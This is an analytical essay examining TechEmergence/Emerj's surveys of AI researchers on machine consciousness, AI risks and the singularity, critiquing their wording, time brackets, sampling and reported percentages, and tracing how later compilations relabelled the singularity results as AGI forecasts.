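# The TechEmergence surveys of AI researchers on the singularity and machine consciousness

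## Who ran the polls and whom they asked

TechEmergence was a small media and market research company that covered artificial intelligence (AI) for business readers. In 2015 it began asking AI researchers when machines might become conscious and which risks of AI worried them most. A few years later it asked a group of mostly the same people when computers might overtake human intelligence, a moment known as the technological "singularity". It published their answers under its new name, Emerj. About thirty people answered each time. The first group included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Nils Nilsson, an emeritus professor at Stanford who had written several books on AI.

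The company's founder, Daniel Faggella, chose the subject out of personal conviction. According to Emerj's short biography, *Daniel Faggella*, he was finishing a master's degree at the University of Pennsylvania at the end of 2012 when he became convinced that further advances in intelligence and sentience would come from AI and neuroscience. He started with articles and interviews on emerging technologies in general, including brain implants and biotechnology, and paid for the work by selling an online retail business.

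In *Conscious AI*, an essay he first wrote in 2016, Faggella argued that machine consciousness matters morally by comparing a vacuum cleaner with a dog. Kicking a vacuum cleaner does it no harm, but kicking a dog is different because a dog is aware. If awareness is what gives a thing moral weight, and engineers might one day build machines with more awareness than any animal or person has, then building them would be about as serious an act as anyone could commit. Faggella acknowledged that this concern did not bring in money. His firm sold research to executives, and he hoped that the profits would later support the wider conversation about ethics. He therefore already held strong views on why the answers to his polls mattered, and he drew on the 2015 replies for a TEDx talk.

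TechEmergence changed its name to Emerj in 2018. Faggella's announcement is undated, but it refers to 2018 as the current year. In it, the company explained that "TechEmergence" was long and easy to get wrong, and that "tech" made it sound like a news blog. Faggella had bought emerj.com two years earlier for $2,000. The old pages moved to the new site, so the 2015 polls now appear under the Emerj name.

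### Intelligence and consciousness

Emerj's *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* defines the singularity as a hypothetical event in which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more modest idea of an AI that can match humans across the full range of intellectual tasks, unlike a program built only to play chess or read X-rays.

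Machine consciousness is about whether a machine has any awareness or experience, regardless of what it can do. A program might beat every human at algebra and feel nothing. A forecast for AGI is therefore also a forecast for consciousness only if the forecaster has a theory that connects them. Some respondents did. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, told TechEmergence that consciousness is a by-product of the ability to think in abstractions, which he expected human-level machines to have, so on his view the two should arrive at roughly the same time. Bengio thought that people could choose whether to give machines a sense of self, and that very intelligent machines could do without one, so on his view the two dates need not be related.

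### The three polls

| | Consciousness poll | Risk poll | FutureScape survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2015 | 2015 or early 2016 | between late 2017 and 2019 |
| Respondents reported | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| Subject | when AI will be capable of self-aware consciousness | the most pressing AI risk over the next 20 years and the next 100 | the singularity: six questions |
| Form of answer | a time bracket and a comment of one to three sentences | free text | a time bracket for the date, free text for other questions |

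The first two polls almost certainly had the same respondents. Each had 33, and all six researchers quoted in Emerj's *Risks of AI*, the write-up of the risk poll, also took part in the consciousness poll. The FutureScape survey, which Emerj published as a series of six articles, covered more topics. Emerj asked when and how the singularity would come, whether AI would merge into a single intelligence or stay fragmented, and what role would remain for humans. The last two questions were whether bodies like the United Nations should help guide AI, and what governments and businesses should do now.

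### From invitation to percentage

The procedure was much the same throughout, and each step of it could push the results one way or another.

According to Emerj's *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?*, TechEmergence recruited for the consciousness poll from two groups: some of the most experienced AI guests from its own interviews, and well-known AGI researchers. Neither group seems representative of the AI profession as a whole. An interview series on emerging technology tends to invite people who have something to say about the far future, and people who work on AGI presumably think it can be done. The panel included Pei Wang, executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, and Ben Goertzel, general chair of the AGI conference series, as well as a philosopher, an economist and an emeritus professor from a business school. It also included sceptics, among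 them Roger Schank and Noel Sharkey. Still, selection bias (the distortion that arises when the people who answer differ from the group they are supposed to represent) is hard to avoid when a panel is drawn from a company's contacts and well-known figures.

We don't know how many people declined to take part, so there is no response rate. When Emerj published the FutureScape results, it acknowledged that the people who replied may be more likely to believe in the singularity and to expect it early. Emerj also cites an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that supports this concern. In that survey, participants from AGI conferences considered a rapid step from human-level AI to superintelligence more likely than other technical researchers did.

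The researchers gave some answers in conversation and some in writing. In a TechCrunch article quoted by the blog Afflictor, Faggella wrote that he had interviewed more than 30 researchers in three months. Emerj says the work took five months and mixed interviews with surveys. An interviewer can ask what a respondent means by "conscious" but can also influence the answer unintentionally, and this interviewer cared a good deal about the topic. A questionnaire influences respondents less but leaves them to interpret the words for themselves. Emerj did not publish who answered by which method, so nobody can check whether the method affected the answers. The FutureScape articles say that Emerj "interviewed" its respondents, but Emerj's *Should the United Nations Play a Role in Guiding Post-Human Artificial Intelligence?* mentions going back to the "originally-typed responses", so at least some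 of the answers to that survey were written.

For the date, respondents chose from a set of time ranges that the company had drawn up beforehand. In the consciousness poll, the options were before 2021, 2021–2035, 2036–2060, 2061–2100, 2101–2200, before 3000, and likely never, with a separate group for people who gave no timeframe. The FutureScape results use the same ranges from 2021 onwards.

The ranges vary widely in length. The one that starts in 2021 covers 15 years, the next 25, the one after that 40, and "before 3000" almost 800. The most popular range therefore depends partly on where the company set the boundaries. Moving one from 2060 to 2050 would change some answers even if nobody's opinion changed. Respondents also could not express doubt with a single tick. A researcher might reasonably think there is a 40% chance of a singularity by 2060, a 20% chance of a later one, and a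 40% chance that it never happens. Ticking either "2036–2060" or "likely never" would capture less than half of that opinion.

TechEmergence then published the answers under the respondents' names, with their credentials and links to their interviews. Readers can therefore see who said what and judge each person's expertise, but naming respondents also affects what they have reason to say. An academic with a reputation for caution may not want a bold date next to their name, while someone with a company or a research programme may want one. Stephen Thaler, an inventor, commented in the consciousness poll that one of his own patents had already brought about conscious machines, and gave its number. Wang wrote that his project already had a preliminary design. Both may have been sincere, but an anonymous poll would have given them less reason to mention their own work.

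Staff then read the free-text answers, created categories and counted how many answers fell into each. Emerj admits that staff created the categories for the risk poll after the survey and that one could argue for others. Some answers were also hard to classify. Danko Nikolic, a neuroscientist, wrote that he saw none of these dangers, but then that AI might widen the gap between rich and poor, so his reply could count as either "no risk" or an economic risk. With 33 respondents, each such decision moves a category by about three percentage points.

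The FutureScape survey relied on this sorting much more heavily. According to Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, respondents described the path to the singularity in their own words, and staff assigned the descriptions to scenarios, putting incomprehensible or irrelevant answers under "other". Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, which covers whether AI would unite or fragment, quotes Charles H. Martin in its discussion of fragmentation, although his answer ends by suggesting that unification may eventually follow. Emerj does not mention having a second person sort the same answers independently, which is the usual way to check how much the counts depend on who does the sorting.

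### When the FutureScape survey took place

The six articles are undated, and the year matters because AI moved quickly in the second half of the 2010s. One answer in Emerj's *The Role of Business and Government Leaders in Guiding Post-Human Intelligence* helps narrow it down. Sean Holden, who teaches machine learning at Cambridge, recommends a "recent report" on machine learning by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the UK transport department's eight principles on computer security in vehicles. The report was published in April 2017 and the principles in August 2017, so Holden cannot have answered before that August. The word "recent" suggests he answered not very long after.

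The articles came out later than that. They bear the name Emerj, which the company adopted in 2018, and Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?* refers to "the late Stephen Hawking", who died in March 2018. When Faggella announced the new name, he mentioned the company's polls on self-awareness and on risk but none on the singularity, and he promised more coverage of AGI, which is consistent with the singularity series not having appeared yet. Emerj's *The International Governance of AI*, which Faggella wrote after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, already refers readers to the singularity results. AIMultiple's *When will singularity happen?* (2024), an overview of such forecasts, dates the survey to 2019.

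The best estimate for the publication date is thus 2019, though the answers may be up to two years older. The consciousness poll and the FutureScape survey are between two and four years apart.

### The same people twice

In November 2018 Emerj restricted the interactive graphics for the consciousness and risk polls to paying members. A copy of the consciousness graphic is still readable on Emerj's site, including the brackets, names, credentials and comments. It lists 32 people, although the company always reported 33. The risk poll's write-up and percentages are still public. *TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks* (Faggella 2016), a post on another website, includes a graphic that groups the researchers' 20-year risks by category. The six public articles on the FutureScape survey give the dates as totals and charts, without names.

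Emerj quotes 32 different people by name across the six articles. That matches the number it says took part, except in one place where it counts "6 out of 33", so every respondent seems to be quoted. Of the 32, 22 are also on the list for the consciousness poll. The ten newcomers are Igor Baikalov, Riza Berkan, Patrick Ehlen, James Hughes, Kevin LaGrandeur, Alex Lu, Charles H. Martin, Miguel Martinez, Jay Perrett and Igal Raichelgauz. Ten people from the consciousness poll are missing from the second group, including Bengio, Goertzel and Nilsson, three of that poll's best-known names. Emerj describes the second group as 32 researchers with PhDs, but it includes Voss, the only person the consciousness poll lists without a doctorate.

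Emerj says that the singularity dates line up "reasonably well" with its past polls, but this agreement is not independent confirmation, because 22 of the 32 people in the second group had also been in the first. If those 22 picked the same bracket again, replacing the other 10 could not move any bracket's share by more than 10 in 32, or about 31 percentage points. And if the company's contacts leaned towards early dates in 2015, most of that lean carried over to the later survey.

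The answers that agree were also to two different questions, one about consciousness and one about superhuman intelligence. Respondents who share Voss's view would give similar dates for both on theoretical grounds. Others may have roughly expected "the big thing" in AI around the middle of the century and picked the matching bracket for either question. The ten newcomers would make a better test because they had not answered before, but their dates are combined with everyone else's.

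## The 2015 poll on machine consciousness

TechEmergence described its consciousness poll question in three ways. In its write-up, Emerj says it asked researchers when they believed, with 90% confidence, that AI would be capable of "self-aware consciousness". Elsewhere the company called this "human-like conscious awareness". In his February 2016 editorial, Faggella wrote that he had asked when machines might be self-aware in the way animals are today.

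A researcher could reasonably give different dates for self-awareness, animal awareness and human-like awareness. Self-awareness can mean only that a program keeps a model of itself and can report what it believes. Steve Omohundro, a physicist who works on AI, commented that some systems already had a model of self. Animal awareness is harder in one way, because a mouse presumably feels pain, which a program does not do merely by keeping a model of itself. It is also easier in another way, because nobody expects a mouse to reflect on its life. Human-like awareness would take both feeling and reflection. Nikolic thought that machines would never quite achieve it, because without a biological body they could not experience hunger or the flu.

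Philippe Pasquier, who runs Metacreative Technologies, wrote that some programs were already conscious if consciousness means only knowing what one believes. But he saw no evidence that machines could have every dimension of human consciousness.

The respondents may have been asked yet another version of the question. Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, put "in the same way humans are" in quotation marks, as if quoting the question, and Mehdi Dastani and Pieter Mosterman used nearly the same phrase. If the phrase did come from the question, the respondents were comparing machines with humans, but Faggella's editorial reported their answers as a comparison with animals.

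The wording of an older poll may have affected its results. At AI@50, a 2006 conference, 41% of respondents said computers would never "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser has pointed out that people may have taken this to be partly about consciousness. Some who answered "never" may therefore have had no doubts about machine intelligence.

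### What 90% confidence does to a date

A researcher whose best guess for conscious machines is 2050, meaning she sees an even chance of them by then, has to name a later year to be 90% confident. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers for both dates, and the median answers were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for a 90% chance. Going from the first date to the second would move the answer from TechEmergence's 2036–2060 bracket to its 2061–2100 bracket, with no change of opinion.

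A researcher who thinks there is an 80% chance that machines will ever be conscious cannot name a year by which she is 90% confident that they will be. Answering "likely never" would contradict her belief that they probably will be conscious someday.

It is unclear whether the respondents did any of this. The instructions for the interactive graphic describe them as people who "guessed that date range as realistic", and Faggella describes 2036–2060 as the period in which eight of them thought sentient machines "likely to emerge". Neither description mentions 90%. Only one of the comments gives a number of years. In it, Massimiliano Versace, who ran the AI company Neurala, expected something similar to consciousness in the next 10 to 20 years, but he did not say how sure he was.

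If the respondents took the 90% seriously, their best guesses were earlier than the published dates. If they ignored it, the write-up overstates their certainty. I suspect they ignored it, since people who chose "2036–2060" were probably just guessing when machines would become conscious, but the published material does not show which is true.

### The answers

The largest group, eight of the 33 respondents (24%), chose 2036–2060. Six (18%) gave no timeframe.

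Faggella presented the result more favourably in his TechCrunch article, "When Will the Machines Wake Up?" The blogger Deane Barker, in *Will the machines ever wake up?*, quotes him as writing that the bulk of the responses, "nearly 50 percent" of those from people comfortable making a prediction, fell between 2021 and 2060. Since 27 people gave a prediction, this probably means 13 of them, or 48%, which would put five in the 2021–2035 bracket. Thirteen is 39% of all 33 respondents. The higher figure comes from merging two brackets and leaving out everyone who declined to name a date, some because they thought the question had no answer.

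The surviving copy of the graphic lists its 32 names together, apparently in the order of the brackets. Thaler, who believed that conscious machines already existed, comes first, and the last six include Omohundro, who thought it too early to predict, and Noel Sharkey, who thought prediction impossible. If the list does follow that order, a reader can estimate most respondents' dates and compare them with their comments.

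### Why they thought machines could be conscious

The most common argument was that humans are themselves physical systems. The economist Robin Hanson said that humans are conscious and that humans are machines. Holden and the linguist Andras Kornai both called people an existence proof, a working example that shows something is possible. Nilsson made the same argument but added that humans are conscious "or at least claim to be".

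Anyone who accepts that consciousness arises from physics and chemistry will find this argument hard to reject, but it shows only that some arrangement of matter can be conscious. It leaves open whether a digital computer can be. Holden seems to have seen this, since he added that he meant "machine" in a very wide sense. The argument also gives no date for machine consciousness, just as the sun proves that nuclear fusion is possible but can't be used to predict when there will be fusion power stations.

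Peter Boltuc, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, argued in three steps that a conscious machine could be built. First, scientists should some day learn how the brain generates the stream of experience. Second, that understanding would give them a blueprint for it. Third, engineers should be able to build the machine by following the blueprint. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, and he gave no date for it more specific than "some day".

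Other respondents thought that consciousness would come with enough complexity or computing power. Keith Wiley, a computer scientist, suspected that it arises naturally from signal-processing networks that are complex enough and connected in the right way, though he called how this happens a central open question. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, saw no insurmountable obstacle. He argued that a baby's mind develops through contact with the world, that the instructions for starting this process take up only a small part of the human genome, and that computers were approaching the complexity of the nervous system. His comment is one of the few that would help with a forecast, because the size of the instructions and the complexity of the computers can at least be estimated. However, it assumes that whatever else a developing brain needs is easy to supply or unimportant.

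Voss tied consciousness to abstract thought, while Bengio thought a sense of self was optional. Bengio also wrote that subjective self-awareness was "not even particularly challenging" to build. If he is right, the date depends on whether anybody wants such a machine as well as whether anybody can build one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought nobody had a reason to want one or to pay for the research, because consciousness does nothing. Neither Bengio nor Yampolskiy appears to have given a date, which makes sense if the outcome is a matter of choice.

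### Why some would not predict

Sharkey objected that science has no adequate theory of consciousness. He did not rule out a conscious computer in principle, but argued that until people know what consciousness is, they cannot know whether it can occur outside living things. He called those who talk about it with certainty "delusional". Omohundro made the point more mildly, while Schank went further, writing that nobody can build something without knowing what it is.

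Schank's claim is too strong, because evolution produced conscious animals without any theory. Faggella reported in the TechCrunch article, as quoted by Afflictor, that many respondents argued that since nature "bumbled its way" to conscious experience, engineers with a better understanding should be able to produce it too. Engineers might also produce it by accident. Sharkey's point still holds, however, because people who built a conscious machine by accident would have no theory with which to recognize that it was conscious.

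Yampolskiy denied that anyone could ever find out whether a machine is conscious, because in his view consciousness is not a scientific concept and no test can detect it. He later wrote *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017), so he seems to have become more hopeful. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Daniel Berleant, an information scientist, also doubted that anyone could know this for certain, but pointed out that no one can be sure other people are conscious either. He was willing to fall back on the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation cannot be told apart from a person's.

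Bruce MacLennan, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, thought research could settle the issue but had not yet done so. Goertzel agreed that understanding would grow but suspected that the scientific method might have to expand first. Mishka Bukatin, a software engineer, hoped that machines smarter than humans would solve the problem if humans kept failing.

These disagreements affect what the dates in this poll mean. Unlike a forecast of human-level chess, which can be checked by playing chess, a forecast of consciousness can be checked only if there is an accepted test, and several respondents doubted that there would be one. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, added that the border between aware and unaware is not sharp, so he expected no sudden change. Anyone who holds that view has to pick a year of arrival more or less arbitrarily.

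### Comments that do not match their brackets

Eyal Amir, who ran a parking technology company, wrote that conscious machines already exist and that self-driving cars would be very self-conscious, but TechEmergence placed him in the 2061–2100 group. Nikolic thought machines would never quite reach human consciousness, and Ungar denied that they would be conscious in the way humans are, yet both seem to be in the 2036–2060 group. Boltuc, who answered "some day", is listed under "before 2021".

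Most of these cases make sense if the researcher answered one question with the date and another with the comment. Amir also wrote that machine consciousness would grow by degrees, so his date may be for human-level consciousness. Nikolic described future machines as conscious even though they would "never quite understand us", so his date may be for a lesser kind of consciousness. Boltuc's answer is harder to explain. For his bracket to be right, scientists would have had to discover how the brain produces experience, and engineers would have had to copy it, all within about five years.

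Thaler's comment about his patent fits his bracket, "before 2021", only because TechEmergence offered no option for "already". The bracket therefore includes both people who believed machines were already conscious and people who expected them to be soon.

The comments also read much more like answers to whether machines can be conscious than to when they will be. Holden's begins "Yes, it's possible." That fits the TechCrunch article, where Faggella said he had asked researchers why they believed or did not believe that consciousness could be replicated. The reasons therefore cannot be used to support the dates. Hanson's argument, for example, would be equally good whether conscious machines were 20 years away or 2,000.

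### The risk poll

The companion poll also had a wording problem. Emerj says it asked for the "most pressing" risks of AI, but Faggella says in his May 2016 post that it asked for the most likely one. An unlikely disaster might still be a pressing risk, so asking for the most likely risk would favour familiar troubles such as job losses.

Among risks over the next 20 years, automation and its economic effects came first with 36% of responses, or 12 people, followed by general mismanagement of AI with 15% and autonomous weapons with 12%. Over 100 years, mismanagement led with 27% and automation fell to 21%. In a group of 33, mismanagement gained about four people and automation lost about five, which is weak evidence of a trend.

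Bach feared that automation would raise output without improving lives unless societies moved away from depending on wages. Kornai was worried about financial algorithms, which he regarded as already superintelligent, with no goal beyond enriching their owners. Thaler saw the greatest risk as humiliation, once people discovered that human minds were less wonderful than they had thought.

A further 18% named no risk for the next 20 years. Emerj describes them as respondents who "didn't give or didn't see" a real one, so the figure may include people who didn't answer as well as people who were unworried. Faggella's post lists these responses as holding that there are no inherent short-term risks. The post also calls the 36.36% who named automation "the majority" of researchers, though almost two-thirds named something else or nothing, and it refers to "all 30 researchers" although its percentages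 only work for 33.

Besides the caveat about its categories, Emerj's own article warned that 33 researchers were "by no means an extensive consensus". The May post omits both warnings, and another website then republished it as Faggella's *Just how scary is Artificial Intelligence?* The poll could not have answered that question, because respondents named a risk but were not asked how large they thought it was.

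### How a split result became a "consensus"

Faggella was less cautious about the consciousness poll. In his editorial, he links to it as "our AI consciousness consensus" and thanks those who took part in the "2015 AI Researcher Consensus", but "consensus" is the wrong word for a poll in which the leading answer had 24%. He also writes that a surprising number of AI researchers believe many people now alive will see conscious AI. That is a fair enough description of the 13 or so who chose dates between 2021 and 2060, at least for younger readers.

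In more than half of the 32 comments, the researchers say fairly plainly that machines can or will be conscious, and few rule it out, although a panel with so many AGI researchers was always likely to lean that way. The word "consensus" might have suited that finding, but on a chart of dates it suggests that the researchers agreed on when machines would become conscious. Their answers ranged from "already" to "never quite", and six gave no date.

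After quoting the figure of nearly 50% for 2021–2060, Barker remarks, "That's just five years away". Only the start of that 40-year span was five years away, and most of the respondents who chose dates within it had probably chosen 2036 or later. Barker then moves straight on to whether the law should protect machines that can feel.

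## The survey on when the singularity will come

In the FutureScape survey, Emerj asked when, if ever, computers would surpass human intelligence. It did not ask about consciousness or when AI would match humans. A researcher might expect human-level AI in 2045 and a singularity 30 years later, or human-level AI and no singularity. The survey's dates are therefore not forecasts of AGI, although later writers have often treated them that way.

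Emerj reported that 45% of respondents expected the singularity before 2060, 34% expected it after 2060, and 21% thought it would likely never happen. It also split the answers at 2100, with 62% expecting the singularity before then and 17% after. The largest group, 24%, chose 2036–2060.

### From percentages back to people

Emerj did not publish the number of people behind each percentage, but the percentages match a total of 29 answers: 13 people (45%), 10 (34%), 6 (21%), 18 (62%), 5 (17%) and 7 (24%). No other total up to 33 produces all six figures. Emerj reports 32 respondents, but 14 out of 32 would be 44% and 15 would be 47%, so no number of people gives 45%. Presumably three of the 32 gave no usable date.

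Subtraction gives the number of people in each bracket. If 13 people chose dates before 2060 and seven of them chose 2036–2060, the other six chose 2021–2035. If 18 chose dates before 2100, the additional five chose 2061–2100.

| Answer | People (reconstructed) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2035 | 6 | 6 |
| 2036–2060 | 7 | 13 |
| 2061–2100 | 5 | 18 |
| after 2100 | 5 | 23 |
| likely never | 6 | 29 |

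These counts are reconstructed, but other remarks in the series support them. In its article on the United Nations, Emerj says that half of the people who answered "never" still wanted international bodies involved, so their number must be even. Emerj also says that the answers for 2101–2200 split equally between "yes", "no" and "hard to tell". Only one person in the whole survey said "hard to tell", so three people must have chosen that bracket, which leaves two for "before 3000".

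Emerj calls "likely never" the second most popular answer, but by this count it tied with 2021–2035. The top answer, 2036–2060, led by only one person. If one of the people who chose it had chosen 2061–2100 instead, four of the five answers in the table would have tied at six people each.

### Where the middle answer falls

Emerj concludes that AI researchers and thought leaders expect the singularity "roughly within the next four to five decades", or by 2059 to 2069, counting from 2019. It also draws on other surveys and the views of two futurists. Whether Emerj's own survey supports this conclusion depends on how one treats the six respondents who said "likely never".

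The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. If "likely never" counts as later than any date, there are 29 answers and the median is the 15th. The first 13 fall before 2060, so the 15th is the second of the five in the 2061–2100 bracket. Emerj's summary holds only if at least two of those five people were thinking of the 2060s, which nobody can tell from a 40-year bracket. If their dates were spread evenly across it, the 15th would fall in the early 2070s, slightly too late for the summary to hold.

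Without the six, 23 answers remain, and the median, the 12th, falls in 2036–2060. Thirteen of the 23 respondents (57%) expected the singularity before 2060, so the summary holds.

The six researchers who chose "likely never," one of the survey's options, should be counted in a claim about what the group expects. Leaving them out is reasonable for estimating when the singularity will come if it comes at all, but Emerj's sentence doesn't include that condition. Even if all three people without a usable date had chosen one before 2060, the total would have been 16 out of 32, or half.

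It's also unclear what the six were denying. Roger Schank called the singularity "nonsense", while Noel Sharkey wrote that machines would get more and more intelligent, but in a direction "orthogonal to that of humans". Sharkey was rejecting the idea that machines and people compete on a single scale, and that doesn't rule out very capable machines. Andras Kornai, by contrast, thought the singularity had already started. Someone who sees it as a long process has to decide which stage to count before choosing a date.

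Even if Emerj had drawn its 29 people at random from a large population of AI researchers, the 45% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 62%, so the true share could easily have been under a third or over half. That interval accounts only for chance in random sampling. Emerj's panel came largely from its own contacts, and the error this adds can't be calculated.

### How they thought it would happen

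Emerj asked respondents to describe the path to the singularity, but not to explain why they chose their dates. Its staff sorted the descriptions into groups.

The largest group, eight people, expected AI to spread gradually, which Emerj calls "intelligence creep". On this view, machines improve a little at a time and take over one task after another, and no single day stands out. Kornai compared it to the replacement of telephone operators by automatic switches, which hardly anyone noticed.

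Five people expected humans and machines to merge. Eyal Amir imagined data from cars, homes and phones flowing through "cognitive prostheses" into people's connected brains, which everyone could then use. Helgi Páll Helgason argued that some such link would be needed because people could not otherwise guide events of that complexity or even understand them.

Two respondents described an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself. In Michael Bukatin's version, engineers build artificial programmers that can work on improving artificial programmers. Each generation would be better at this than the last, so progress could speed up without further human help.

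Only Robin Hanson expected brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a particular person's brain and build a model of it cell by cell. Each model cell would respond to signals as the original did. The model would behave like that person but could run much faster.

Emerj put the remaining three people under "neuromorphic", or brain-like, AI, but they disagreed. Peter Voss wanted developers to move from machine learning on big data to designs that resemble human thought. Roman Yampolskiy expected superintelligence to come from scaling up deep neural networks to the size of the human brain, which is much closer to the approach Voss wanted developers to abandon. Charles H. Martin expected engineers to reverse engineer the brain part by part and rebuild each function in hardware.

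The article is confusing about which route was the most popular. It first says that 43% expected AI to develop general reasoning, then calls the merger, with 19%, the "most popular individual scenario", although the gradual group was larger. Staff apparently formed the gradual group by combining three narrower answers, each less common than the merger. The ranking depends on how finely they divided the answers.

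### Routes and dates

Emerj also charted the routes people expected against the dates they chose. Both people who described an intelligence explosion chose 2021–2035. Of the three in the brain-like group, one chose 2021–2035 and two chose the next bracket. In the merger group, two people chose the first of the three brackets up to 2100, one chose the second and two chose the third. Hanson was the only person in the brain emulation group, but Emerj gives its date as the 23rd century or later in one place and the 22nd century in another.

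Emerj suggests that brain-like AI has early dates because engineers already have the brain as a model, and that the merger dates form two humps because respondents disagreed about the pace of biotechnology. But three people can easily choose early dates by coincidence, and the two humps are just two people, then one, then two.

The gradual group is large enough to take more seriously. Nobody in it chose 2021–2035, and only one person chose 2036–2060. If all eight gave a date, as the reconstructed counts suggest, the other seven chose dates after 2060. Of the 15 other people who gave a date, 12 chose one before 2060, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

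However, part of it may come from how staff sorted the answers. Someone who expects a late singularity is likely to write that many steps remain, and staff would file that answer under gradual change. Sean Holden, for example, wrote that progress will be incremental and that there is "a very long way left to go". Staff could have put Riza Berkan in either of two groups. Emerj quotes him among the people who thought the singularity would never happen, but in reply to another question he wrote that the transition "will happen gradually, one stone at a time".

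### The other questions

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers | People implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI unite or fragment? | fragment: 58% | unite: 21%; neither or both: 21% | about 24 |
| Will humans have a role afterwards? | yes: 63% | uncertain: 33%; no: one person | about 27 |
| Should international bodies play a role? | yes: 63% | no: 23%; not yet: three people; hard to tell: one person | about 30 |
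| Should businesses and governments act now? | yes: 81% | no: 19% | about 32 |
| What about regulation? | avoid it: 63% | needed: 34%; not mentioned: 3% | about 32 |

The figure of 63% appears three times, representing about 17, 19 and 20 people. Emerj excluded some answers when calculating the percentages and didn't report how many remained.

Competition was the most common reason respondents gave for expecting many separate AIs, though only 17% gave it. James Hughes considered it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one from Google or Russia. Yampolskiy expected the opposite, because he thought developers would converge on the best algorithms and share their data. Both arguments depend on whether the owners of AI systems will cooperate, which is more a political and business question than a technical one.

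Emerj describes its respondents as "overall fairly optimistic" about the role of humans, but the answers it counts as ones in which humans still matter include Kornai's prediction that rich people will live comfortably and the poor "will be ignored". Five respondents said AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Kevin LaGrandeur put the chance of humanity being on the verge of extinction at 50-50.

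### For international rules but against regulation?

The last two 63% results are hard to reconcile. About 19 people wanted international bodies to play a role, and Emerj says the most common type of answer, by far, was that these bodies need to regulate AI. Yet in the final article Emerj reports that 63% of respondents, or about 20 people, said regulation should be avoided. With only 32 respondents, at least seven must have held both views.

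A person might want a United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons but no rules for commercial software, or might see the UN as a place for discussion. Hughes wanted international bodies involved but regarded the existing ones as "just the best we have right now". Someone else could support a role for such bodies in principle but doubt that today's institutions would regulate well.

The answers Emerj prints suggest a simpler explanation. The final article quotes 22 of them, and only Voss argues outright against restricting AI, saying a ban would leave development to outlaws and powerful entities. Five others are grouped with him under "do nothing", mostly because they thought action was pointless or unnecessary. None of the other 16 opposes regulation. Amir wanted governments to start regulating at once, Holden saw a role for legislation, and Pieter Mosterman proposed an international board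 to oversee which problems people give to AI. Even if all six people in the "do nothing" group and all ten whose answers Emerj does not print opposed regulation, the total would be 16, not 20.

Several of the printed answers do not mention regulation. Igal Raichelgauz only advised leaders to keep up with progress in AI, and Steve Omohundro asked for wider understanding and more support for people working on the issues. Yet Emerj says that only one person (3%) did not mention regulation. Most likely its staff recorded whether each answer called for regulation, and the article then described every "no" as opposition. Some of the quotations are shortened, so the missing parts could contain objections, but the 63% is not reliable evidence that AI researchers opposed regulation.

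The advice from the "never" group makes more sense given that many people were thinking of present-day AI. Sharkey and James Hendler saw a case for governing AI that did not depend on any of the predicted dates. Sharkey expected no singularity but wanted a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Hendler called the singularity a distraction from the question of how to control the effects of the technology.

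### How the dates became forecasts of AGI

The survey reached a much wider audience through AIMultiple, a technology research firm that maintains a compilation of AGI predictions. The compilation's 2024 version reported that "32 AI experts participated in a survey on AGI timing" and gave the split of 45%, 34% and 21%. These are Emerj's numbers, but Emerj had asked about the singularity. AIMultiple treated the singularity and AGI as the same thing, so it could place Emerj's answers next to surveys about human-level AI.

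The relabelling matters because superhuman intelligence should arrive no earlier than human-level intelligence, and perhaps much later. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and the singularity in 2070 would be in Emerj's "after 2060" group, but under AIMultiple's label they would seem to expect AGI after 2060. This makes researchers in the late 2010s look more sceptical about AGI than they may have been, which exaggerates any later shift towards early dates.

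The 2024 version also said that in every survey it covered, a majority expected the singularity before 2060. In Emerj's survey 45% did, so the statement would be true only of the people who gave a date.

Cem Dilmegani's May 2025 version, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, kept the 32 experts and the AGI label. By November 2026, Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* no longer gave the number of respondents. It calls the entry "AI Experts' Survey on AGI Timing", although the entry's last line and the title of the source in the footnote still refer to the singularity. A reader who sees the entry beside a survey of 2,778 researchers can no longer tell that it had about 30 respondents.

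It's unclear how the survey affects AIMultiple's main chart, which plots an average expected year of AGI. Emerj published the share of respondents in each date bracket but no average or median year, so anyone adding the survey to the chart would have to choose a year for it. Dilmegani does not give one. According to the method note, the scientific predictions come from ten peer-reviewed papers. Emerj's web articles are not peer-reviewed, so the survey may be on the list but not in the chart.

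Combining answers to different questions can also make it look as if opinion changed when it did not. A reader asked AIMultiple why the chart showed scientists in 2012 expecting AGI in 2045 and scientists in 2018 expecting it in 2068. Sıla Ermut, the firm's analyst, replied that researchers had perhaps realized how difficult general intelligence was. But the later date may only reflect the 2018 survey's different respondents and its demanding question, which was when AI could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for.

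### What the press repeated

In 2025 several news outlets reported on AIMultiple's compilation, which by then covered 8,590 predictions. Emerj's 32 respondents accounted for less than half a percent of them. None of the stories below mentions Emerj or gives its percentages.

Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* comes closest. It mentions forecasts from 2019 in which researchers expected AGI by 2060 or "possibly never at all". AIMultiple listed two surveys from that year. The larger one, *Forecasting AI Progress*, put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 at 50%, while 21% of respondents to Emerj's survey said the singularity would never happen. Live Science's sentence probably combines the two results, which would mean it presents doubts about the singularity as doubts about AGI. However, the article also describes AGI as having "superhuman intelligence",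 which is closer to the singularity that Emerj asked about.

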